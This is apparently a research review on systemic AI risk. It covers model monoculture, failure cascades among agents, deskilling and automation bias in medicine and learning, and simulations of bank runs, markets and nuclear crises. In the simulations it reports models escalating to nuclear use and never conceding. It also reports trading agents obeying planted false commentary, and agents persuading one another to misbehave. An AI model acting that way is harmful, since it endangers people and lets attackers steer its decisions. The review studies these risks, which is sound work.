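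In 2021 the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that a monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same or very similar models, can do harm even without a sudden shock. They considered two employers who hire from the same pool and can each use either a shared ranking algorithm or their own, less accurate evaluator. The algorithm can be the better choice for each employer whatever the other does. But if both use it, the employer who hires second takes the next name on the same list instead of getting an independent assessment. The two employers can therefore make better hires overall with independent evaluators, even though each evaluator is less accurate than the algorithm.

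Individual and collective interests conflict here, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The result shows that a monoculture can lower the quality of decisions, but not that it usually does. A sufficiently accurate algorithm would improve both hires even when shared.

Rejected applicants also lose when firms use similar models. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, point out that someone who applies to several such firms may in effect get closer to a single try. If each firm instead trains its model on separate data, and each model has a chance q of wrongly rejecting a given person, the chance that all t firms do so is q^t.

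Cohen and colleagues then ask whether several models trained on one dataset could be nearly as independent. This can work when an error comes from random choices during training, but it fails when the error comes from a gap in the data. For example, if a sample is just large enough to include one member of a rare group on average, there is about a 37% chance that it includes none, and every model trained on it may then reject qualified members of that group. Retraining on the same sample can't fix this, but seven times as much data would cut the chance of missing the group to about 0.1%.

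### The dispute over measuring monoculture

Researchers have tested whether real AI models form a monoculture by measuring how often they agree. Wang and Saxena, for instance, cite a finding that ten forecasting models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. But even models with nothing in common would sometimes agree, so the answer depends on how much agreement we would expect from such models.

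A common baseline for how often two models should be right or wrong together uses only their accuracy, ignoring that some questions are harder than others. For example, two unrelated models might answer every easy question correctly and half of the hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of each. Both score 75%. From those scores alone, we would expect them to be right or wrong together on 62.5% of questions. They match on 75%, and this gap could be mistaken for shared error even though it comes only from the mix of easy and hard questions.

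In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed two large collections of test results that earlier researchers had used as evidence of monoculture. Once they accounted for the difficulty of the questions, the excess agreement between models shrank substantially and became slightly negative for some pairs.

That doesn't settle the matter, because researchers infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If similar models all miss a question because of a shared blind spot, the question looks hard and the monoculture can go unnoticed. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with 40 models of the same type that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The 40 seemed independent when tested alone, and their similarity showed up only when the comparison included other types of model. Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away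 any amount of agreement.

The dispute over the cause matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger of cascades. If every bank's model fails on the same unusual day, the banks are in trouble whether the models failed because of shared training or because the problem was hard. But buying from different suppliers helps only if the suppliers' models fail on different problems.

### What separation and variety can achieve

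Nagaraj and Lee use the network model to compare two protections for large groups of AI agents. One is to run the agents on different AI models, which makes a fault or attack less likely to pass from one agent to another and so lowers R. The threshold stays at 1, but a group whose R was above it may end up below it. If R is 2, halving the chance of transmission is just enough to prevent a large cascade.

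Dividing agents into isolated groups limits the damage from a cascade. At R = 2, a cascade that starts in one place reaches 80% of the agents when they form a single group, 40% when they are split into two equal groups, 20% with four and 5% with sixteen. This limit does not hold if an attacker can strike every group at once.

It also fails if the groups are separate in only one respect. AI agents can compromise each other through shared passwords and software, but one agent may also persuade another to do something harmful. If technical links give an R of 0.8 and persuasion adds 0.4, the total is 1.2, and a large cascade can reach 31% of the agents. An inspector who checked only the technical links would call this system safe. The sum assumes that an agent persuaded to misbehave can then spread the failure by both routes. If such an agent can only persuade others, this particular system stays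 below the threshold.

Neither protection removes an exposure that all the agents share. A faulty update from a shared supplier reaches separated groups directly, without spreading from one to another. Using different models avoids that fault, but the agents may still run on the same cloud service or read the same false news report.

Nagaraj and Lee show the effect by averaging the harm in the worst 5% of cases. In their example, independent faults cause an average of 0.15 units of harm per agent, and 3% of the time a shared fault adds 1 unit to every agent. The overall average is then 0.18, but the average in the worst 5% of cases is 0.75, however many agents there are. Without the shared fault, the worst-case average would approach 0.15 as the number of agents grew, because independent faults average out. Lowering the 0.75 requires preventing the shared fault or exposing fewer agents to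 it, for example by releasing each update to a small group first.

Agents that share no model could still fail together if they copy each other more in a crisis. If each agent passes on a fraction λ of its peers' average behaviour, the total effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − λ), the same sum as in the branching model. If λ rises from 10% on calm days to 60% in a crisis, this factor rises from 1.1 to 2.5 for all agents at once. Dividing agents into separate groups reduces this effect only slowly, and only if the groups face crises at different times.

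### From systemic risk to global catastrophe

These models describe how a failure spreads through a network, but not how much it harms people. Arnscheidt and colleagues connect the two in a framework for global catastrophic risk. Their rough benchmark for a global catastrophe is the death of at least a tenth of humanity, which could be far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

They divide the risk into four parts. A hazard is the event that could do the damage, such as a new virus, and vulnerability is whatever makes society suffer badly from it. Amplification is the process that makes the total harm much larger than the direct impact. People's reactions can contribute, as when governments restrict exports because food prices are high, which usually raises prices further. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere could cool the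 planet, for instance, but temperatures would rise very quickly if the spraying suddenly stopped.

Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that vulnerability is growing because the world is becoming more connected, less diverse and more dependent on technology that no one person fully understands. For example, a few staple grains from a few countries and companies supply a growing share of the world's food. This concentration raises output in normal years but leaves fewer alternatives if one crop or supplier fails.

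The framework is most useful for correcting lists that treat dangers separately, since the same virus or software fault can be a nuisance in one society and a disaster in another. It doesn't show that a global cascade is likely, and Arnscheidt and colleagues stress that we don't know all the possible outcomes or how likely they are. Its claims about AI rely partly on the arguments of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, so it shouldn't count as independent support for those arguments.

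### Which numbers are measured

| Quantity | What is known |
|---|---|
| R = 1 as the threshold | Derived mathematically; a threshold exists in many kinds of network, but its exact position varies |
| About 2.45 links per node for paired networks | Derived for random, fully dependent networks and checked by simulation |
| Excess agreement between AI models | Measured, but the result depends on the baseline and on which models researchers compare |
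| How much AI agents copy each other | Measured in a trading experiment, but not under stress |
| Chance that a failure passes between AI agents | Tests of attacks give some figures; almost no data from real use |
| Chance of a fault that hits every user of a model | A guess |

Nagaraj and Lee describe all their numerical parameters as illustrative. The chance of a shared fault is especially hard to estimate because there may have been one such event or none. Even ten years without one would be weak evidence that the chance is low. If the yearly chance were 26%, about one decade in twenty would still pass without a shared fault.

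More incident data wouldn't necessarily reveal why many agents failed together, because a hidden shared fault, a chain of failures and mutual copying can all produce the same overall figures. To tell these apart, investigators would need to trace individual failures, or change which agents can communicate with each other and see what happens.

Copying is the easiest of these to study. Nagaraj and Lee report a 2025 experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI models played a trading game originally run with finance professionals. The models followed their own private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, so the models copied less. They began to follow the crowd when instructed to maximise profit and when copying was profitable. Nobody has yet tested whether AI agents copy each other more in a crisis, but researchers could do so by repeating the game with less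 time and conflicting information.

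## Experiments on people who rely on AI for decisions

In the network models, a cascade does less damage if people can catch a bad output or do the work by hand until the system recovers. Experiments can test whether people who rely on AI keep those abilities. Medicine and education suit such tests because researchers can score the answers.

Automation bias means accepting wrong advice from a machine, sometimes in place of a correct judgement of one's own. Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of use. People can also keep an ability but stop noticing when they need it. A radiologist who could find a tumour unaided may no longer look closely where the software has marked nothing. Researchers measure automation bias by giving people wrong advice, and deskilling by taking the advice away. Lapses of attention are harder to isolate, because a radiologist who didn't look closely gets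 the same score as one who has lost the ability to recognise a tumour.

### Wrong advice and how often people catch it

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, but for half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 20.

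If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on each of those cases. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

Both groups had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether the misled physicians did worse than they would have without it. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggests they might have done worse. Correct advice made good decisions much more likely, but wrong advice lowered accuracy below the baseline.

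Whether AI advice helps overall depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The AI improves her accuracy only if less than 37.5% of its advice is wrong. In the Pakistani trial half of the advice was wrong, so the trial is useful for measuring how vulnerable doctors are to wrong advice but is a poor guide to the net effect in a clinic. Even a doctor who gains on average may become a worse safeguard against a cascade, because she may accept the same mistakes as everyone else who consults that model.

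Doctors can also ignore good AI advice, so telling them to distrust AI wouldn't solve this problem. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model did well by itself.

Another trial tested a way to help physicians tell good advice from bad. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in the advice for three. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each case. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group that saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

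The ratings came from averaging three other language models, so the physicians did better partly because they had warnings from other AI systems. Other models may easily spot a planted error, but they could miss an error that a model makes by itself if they tend to make the same one. The doctor would then see a green light despite the error.

Oversight also worked in a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical language model, described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) in 6.5% of its responses, though the true figure may be higher because this counts only those they noticed. They caught most of the hallucinations, and cardiologist and model together made fewer errors overall. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students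 with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either students or the model alone, so they must have improved on some of its answers.

Alongside the model of decisive coalitions, Boudreaux proposed measuring how often people overrule AI, but this measure is ambiguous. Planting errors outside trials could help to interpret it. If staff who rarely overrule the system still catch planted errors, the low rate is reassuring.

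### Endoscopists before and after AI

Colonoscopy provides some of the most direct measurements of skill. AI software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen during the examination. When clinics switch it off, researchers can count how often unaided doctors find an adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and in the three months after, when the same doctors were using AI on other days. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval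 1.6 to 10.5).

The study is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in patients' age, sex and other characteristics and still found a fall, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which is when they inspect the bowel.

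After AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it beforehand. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills it had already weakened. But we would see the same pattern if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) reached a different result in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas.

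| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced Norwegians while they had it. Neither Norwegian group's unaided results changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

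When researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on some days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. Both teams cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the marker might search less even when it is off, then return to her old habits once AI is permanently removed. If that happened in Poland, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors were paying less attention but had not lost their skill.

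The Norwegian study doesn't rule out lasting harm. The less experienced doctors reached the last phase about 17 months after the first, and practice during that time might have improved their results and hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies after the AI was removed. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the software, perhaps because they paid little attention to it, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

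Direct evidence of this kind is scarce. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only the Polish study on clinicians' skill after exposure to AI. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study, in which unaided detection held steady over three years, though the doctors may also have improved with experience in that time.

### Learning with and without AI

The Polish doctors learned their skills long before AI arrived. People who start with AI may never acquire such skills, and researchers can test this with randomised trials of learning.

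*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three such experiments with 1,222 Americans. Some participants practised with GPT-5 in a sidebar, then lost it without warning and were given three more questions to answer alone. The others worked without AI throughout. Anyone could skip a question without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

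| Experiment | Final questions solved: after AI / never had AI | Final questions skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying the AI's answers. When the researchers instead excluded people based on a pretest taken without AI, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

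How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the improved experiment, 61% of those who had the AI said they used it mainly to get answers, and this group solved 65% of the final questions. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for hints may already have been more interested in learning.

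Each experiment lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterwards. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers. Some participants may have skipped questions because they were annoyed to lose the assistant, and might have recovered by the next day.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, used a task closer to real work. They asked 52 mostly junior software developers to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them knew. Those with an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Anthropic, the AI company whose researchers ran the trial, reports that the gap was largest in debugging (finding out why code fails). The Decoder reports that the developers without AI ran into more errors specific to the library, which apparently helped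 them understand it. Here too, scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. According to InfoQ (2026), developers who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people used AI more when it cost less, and those who requested it did worse once it was no longer available. Cheaper AI could therefore reduce practice even if nobody decides to stop practising.

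AI use can also be associated with better unaided skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed more signs of AI use improved more slowly, but only among those who were not on the rosters of two elite contests. Among newcomers who reached one of these contests, those whose practice records showed a larger increase in signs of AI use performed better without AI. This evidence is observational, and selection could explain it, because AI-free qualifying rounds screen out people who let AI replace their practice and leave those who used it to learn. This gives employers and universities a reason to keep some AI-free exams, since work done with AI can look the same whether or not the person could do it alone.

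### From individual skill to an institution's ability to recover

If staff can't do a task themselves, they may be unable to check the AI's work, take over during an outage or train their successors. An institution in that position would struggle to take decisions back from AI even if its leaders wanted to. Experiments have tested some parts of this argument better than others.

The debugging result is the most relevant to checking AI output, because people need that skill to supervise AI-written code. But Shen and Tamkin gave the developers a quiz and did not measure how many AI errors they missed. The cardiology trial did measure checking, but by people who already had the skill. To connect the two results, researchers would have to follow the same people as they lose skill and measure the errors they then miss.

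Better AI could compensate for weaker checking. If a system errs in 4% of cases and staff catch three quarters of the errors, 1% of cases go wrong. If staff come to catch only a quarter, 3% go wrong, but a better system that erred in 1.3% of cases would bring this back to about 1%. Greater accuracy doesn't help when the system is down, however, so an institution can become more fragile in an outage even as it gets safer in normal operation.

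Liu and colleagues came closest to testing an outage by removing the assistant without warning. Their participants did worse, but most could still do the task. The Polish doctors still found adenomas in more than a fifth of their patients. Tests of individuals don't reproduce a real outage, in which many people would lose the same tool at once while work piled up.

None of these experiments tested whether people who learned with AI can train others. A hypothetical office illustrates the danger. It starts with 40 analysts who can all work by hand, two of them retire each year, and every recruit learns to work only with AI. The office needs 15 people who can work by hand to get through an outage. It has 16 after 12 years and 14 after 13. No analyst has lost any skill, so a study that tested the same analysts every year would find no deskilling. The office could avoid the problem by training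 some recruits without AI, if competition allowed it.

### Months of evidence, decades of risk

Some writers are quick to extrapolate from individual skills to whole industries. Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025), in supplementary notes to *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?*, claim that human cognitive skills are already declining as the gap with AI grows, and treat loss of human control over industry as a likely result. They concede that only long-term observation can settle this. Experiments lasting minutes, or even two years, can't show whether small losses build up over a career or level off once people adapt.

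Gradual disempowerment concerns the loss of power, which these trials also don't measure. They test skills, such as working with fractions or finding polyps, and people can lose a skill without losing power, as most of us did when calculators replaced long division. In the medical trials, the doctors could reject the AI's advice and make the final decision.

Existing data also leave what *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls the "stock–formation gap". Controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only in small groups. Records of everyday AI use cover far more people but mostly show them applying skills they already have, not whether newcomers are acquiring those skills.

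Researchers could follow trainees in many hospitals or public offices for ten years, vary how much the trainees practise without AI, and occasionally switch AI off for a whole department. They would learn how quickly an institution loses its ability to work without AI and how long it takes to rebuild that ability. To show that the loss was permanent, they would also need evidence that people could not relearn the work, or that whoever held power by then would not let them.

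## Experiments with groups of AI agents

Trials with doctors and students measure people one at a time. Researchers study what might happen when many institutions hand decisions to AI by putting language models into a simulated bank, market or international crisis. Each model acts for one party, a program keeps the accounts and enforces the rules, and the researchers measure how the whole system fares.

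A group of agents needs to be measured as a group because sensible behaviour by each member can add up to a bad result. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, call behaviour emergent when it arises from interaction and nobody could deduce it from the parts alone. In a bank run, for example, each depositor who withdraws is being prudent, but together the withdrawals can make the bank fail.

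### Banks, borrowers and crowdfunding

*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) introduces FRAIL, a framework for testing this kind of problem. In its bank-run environment, 15 depositors have 15 units in a bank that keeps 1.125 in cash and the rest in long-term assets. In each of 12 rounds, every depositor either stays or withdraws at face value. Those who stay to the end receive 1.114 per unit if the bank survives.

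Withdrawals harm the bank because, once its cash runs out, it has to sell assets early, getting only 0.85 for an asset that would have paid 1.131 at maturity. To pay out one unit, it then gives up assets that would have been worth about 1.33 and cancels only 1.114 of debt. Each unit withdrawn this way reduces the bank's safety margin by about 0.22, and the bank becomes insolvent when withdrawals pass 8.48 units.

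A depositor still in the bank at that point gets back about 0.84 per unit. Staying gains 0.114 if the bank survives and loses about 0.16 if it fails. A depositor that could choose only once would therefore gain on average by staying only if the bank's chance of survival was above roughly 59%.

In the debt-rollover environment, eight creditors decide at different times whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose assets don't start paying out until the fourth of seven rounds. In the crowdfunding environment, a project can launch only if backers pledge 14 of the 15 available units. Pledged money earns no interest in the meantime, so each backer gains by letting others pledge first.

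Fu and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with five runs per model in each condition. Every agent in a run used the same model. The agents couldn't communicate in the basic version, and nobody told them to cause trouble. The bank still failed in 27 of 35 runs (77%), the borrower defaulted in 29 (83%) and the crowdfunding project failed to launch in eight (23%). Crowdfunding did better because a backer who hesitates does no damage. Of the 29 defaults, 26 came before the borrower's first assets paid out.

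A model's results in one environment poorly predicted its results in another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash kept the bank from failing in all five runs but defaulted in all five debt runs. Claude Sonnet 5 let the bank fail in every run but avoided default in three of the five debt runs. Five runs are too few to rank the models, since a model that failed all five could plausibly have a true success rate of up to 43%.

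The researchers then let agents promise to keep their money in, and the program enforced the promises. They compared three arrangements. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder could pay agents to commit. In the second, it could ask them to sign an unpaid agreement that they could leave with notice. In the third, the agents could form their own coalition, whose members saw how much the others had committed.

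| Share of runs that failed | No commitments | Paid commitments | Unpaid agreements | Coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank run | 77% | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Debt rollover | 83% | 49% | 37% | 43% |
| Crowdfunding | 23% | 3% | 14% | 14% |

Paying for commitments helped less in the bank and debt runs because the promised payments counted as new debts, and the bank or borrower used them sparingly. Payment led to the most crowdfunding launches, but these came in round 3.3 on average, barely earlier than without commitments, while successful coalitions launched in round 1.3 on average.

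In the bank and debt environments, runs in which agents committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 37% when they committed 10% or less. Fu and colleagues think early commitments gave the other agents a reason to stay. Part of the effect is arithmetic, though. The bank becomes insolvent only after 8.48 of the 15 units leave, so locking in 6.52 makes insolvency impossible while the lock holds. Coalitions locked in an average of 6.35 in the first round. But the stated probability of withdrawing also stayed near 20% among agents outside the coalitions, whereas it rose towards 53% without any commitments.

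In all nine banks that failed despite a coalition, the depositors were agents using one of the two GPT-5.6 models. A rule that works for most agents may therefore do little for others, and a regulator who had tested it only on five of the other models would have thought it always worked.

The failure rates aren't forecasts, because Fu and colleagues chose finances under which the bank would survive if depositors coordinated and could fail if they didn't. The prompt also reminded depositors that heavy withdrawals may be a sign of risk. But the fragility doesn't depend on one exact set of finances. When the researchers gave the bank better assets and more cash, 17 out of 20 banks still failed with four of the models without commitments.

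### When every trader agrees

FRAIL's depositors brought down the bank by responding to each other's withdrawals. Agents can also do damage by responding in the same way to outside information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked whether leading models trade alike, whether a market becomes less stable as more of them join, and whether shared information makes matters worse.

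To test whether models trade alike, the researchers gave seven models 64 scenarios that varied a share's price relative to its true value, its recent price movements and analysts' opinions of it. For each model, they subtracted the trading explained by the gap between price and value, then compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had more similar remainders. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, together with whether the two models shared a developer, explained 58% of the variation in similarity. Sharing a developer made no significant difference by itself.

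Shared trading habits, like the shared faults in the network models, don't average out as the group grows. If the remainders of *N* traders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding traders shrinks only the first term. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Ten independent models would have cut the variance to 0.0021, but ten models as similar as these would cut it only to about 0.011, and adding more could not bring it below 0.010.

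These remainders aren't necessarily mistakes. Two models that react sensibly to an analyst's warning will look alike on this measure, and weak models may look different from the rest partly because their answers are erratic. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't independent observations, which makes the link with capability less certain than the reported statistics imply.

To study stability, Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one share. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were copies of one language model that saw a noisy estimate of the true value, and the others bought and sold at random. With each of the three models, the price followed the true value more closely as AI agents replaced random traders. When all the traders were AI agents, the price was off by an average of 1.3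 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet is the most capable of the three but did worst because it placed the smallest orders when the price was wrong.

AI agents priced the share worse than random traders did when they were all given the same false information. In this version, every agent read the same eight pieces of market commentary each round. When the comments pointed in different directions, the AI agents still priced the share better than random traders did. But when all eight claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30% too high, and told traders to use a lower figure, the average error in an all-AI market rose to five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% under the mixed commentary to 68% with Gemini, 54% with Haiku and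 42% with Sonnet under the false commentary.

This last experiment measures obedience as much as herding. If every trader follows the instruction, a share worth 120 will trade at about 92 to 96, even if the traders have nothing else in common. The result is most relevant to firms whose agents all read a news feed that an attacker could tamper with. It is weaker evidence on whether agents would convince each other of a false belief that no one had given them.

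The study also doesn't directly show that better models make markets riskier. Ross and colleagues found that capable models resemble each other, but each of their simulated markets contained copies of a single model, so resemblance between different models could not have affected the results. To test whether it makes markets riskier, they would need to compare markets containing several different strong models with markets containing several different weak ones. The false-commentary experiment also had only three runs per condition.

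### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying AI from different developers protects institutions only if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. They compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the Hugging Face leaderboard, and the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs, and rated a quarter of the résumé-job pairs by hand for comparison.

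When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On Helm, the estimated agreement was 60% for two models of average accuracy from different developers and about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. A shared developer added 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face, but the effect on the résumé ratings was not statistically significant. Ross and colleagues may have found no effect of a shared developer because only about three of their 21 pairs had one.

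Random guessing is too low a baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Suppose one of the three wrong answers attracts 70% of the models that err, and the other two attract 15% each. Two models that err independently will then agree 53.5% of the time, which would account for most of the gap between 33% and 60%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores the difficulty of the questions. Like the measures that Jo and colleagues criticised, their figures therefore can't show how much of the agreement comes from shared training.

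A hiring simulation illustrates the consequences. Suppose 20 firms with the same vacancy each interview the top quarter of applicants. If every firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. That share rose to about 20% when each firm used a randomly chosen language model, and it would be 75% if all the firms used the same model. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable. Accuracy mattered more than variety for the quality of the firms' hires, which was highest when each firm used a recent model from a different developer.

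Shared mistakes also make AI systems unreliable judges of each other. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer. The study covered models from 2025 or earlier. If more accurate models still share more errors, newer models would agree on their errors even more often.

### Simulated nuclear crises

Simulated wars test whether AI systems advising or acting for rival states would escalate a crisis that people might have contained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to all-out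 nuclear war.

The table gives the share of its games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves.

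GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so Payne can't fully separate its effect from that of the story. But testing GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have made it seem restrained.

The strategic war column includes wars that the models didn't choose. To simulate accidents, the program sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one. Both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars happened this way, and only Gemini ever chose one. A forum critique, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, fairly objects that these accidents could only escalate, happened 46 times in 21 games and counted towards the models' results. Claude's record of no strategic wars could be partly luck, and some of the tactical strikes may also have been accidents.

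Press coverage of the study centred on the figure of 95%, which had two different meanings. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave it as the share of games in which models used nuclear weapons. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), a press release from Payne's own university, King's College London, gave it as the share with nuclear threats. Payne uses 95% for games in which both sides made nuclear signals. The Axios and King's figures may both be right, because Panda and Reddie's *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) also reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, counting any game in which at least one side struck. Only three of the 21 games ended in strategic nuclear war.

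Panda and Reddie, who both study nuclear escalation with human players, object to treating such games as wargames, because a wargame exists to draw out human judgement and models that play each other produce data about models. They are also not surprised by the escalation. Published writing on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to accept defeat, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons. Models that learned from these texts would learn the same bias. Panda and Reddie offer this as a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it.

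They are right that we can learn little from the games about how a president would act. But if armed forces come to rely on AI advice, the models' behaviour matters in its own right. Their explanation would then be a reason for more concern, because rival states' systems would have learned from the same books. There is also some evidence that models differ from people here. In a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

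### From simulations to real institutions

Small changes in a prompt's wording can alter what a model does in these experiments. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several of nine models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A bank or defence ministry would write its own prompts, probably much longer ones, and its agents might be more or less cautious as a result. Researchers could repeat each experiment with many differently worded prompts to measure how much the result depends on the instructions rather than the model.

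The simulations also leave out institutions that exist to stop failures from spreading. FRAIL's bank has no central bank to lend it cash and no deposit insurance, which gives many real depositors little reason to run. The simulated share market has no regulator who can halt trading and no human investors who ignore the commentary. Such investors could profit by buying a share worth 120 for 94. Whether their buying would correct the price depends on how much money they have and how long they can wait. In the nuclear games, each model decides without advisers, allies or a public to answer to.

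The simulations also omit some weaknesses of real systems. In FRAIL, the bank's failure doesn't spread to other banks or the firms that depend on them. Its agents act in rounds, whereas real ones could act within seconds.

Fu and colleagues had no human depositors for comparison, so the 77% doesn't show whether AI agents do better or worse than the people they would replace would do under the same rules. People cause bank runs too. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw more than $40 billion in a single day.

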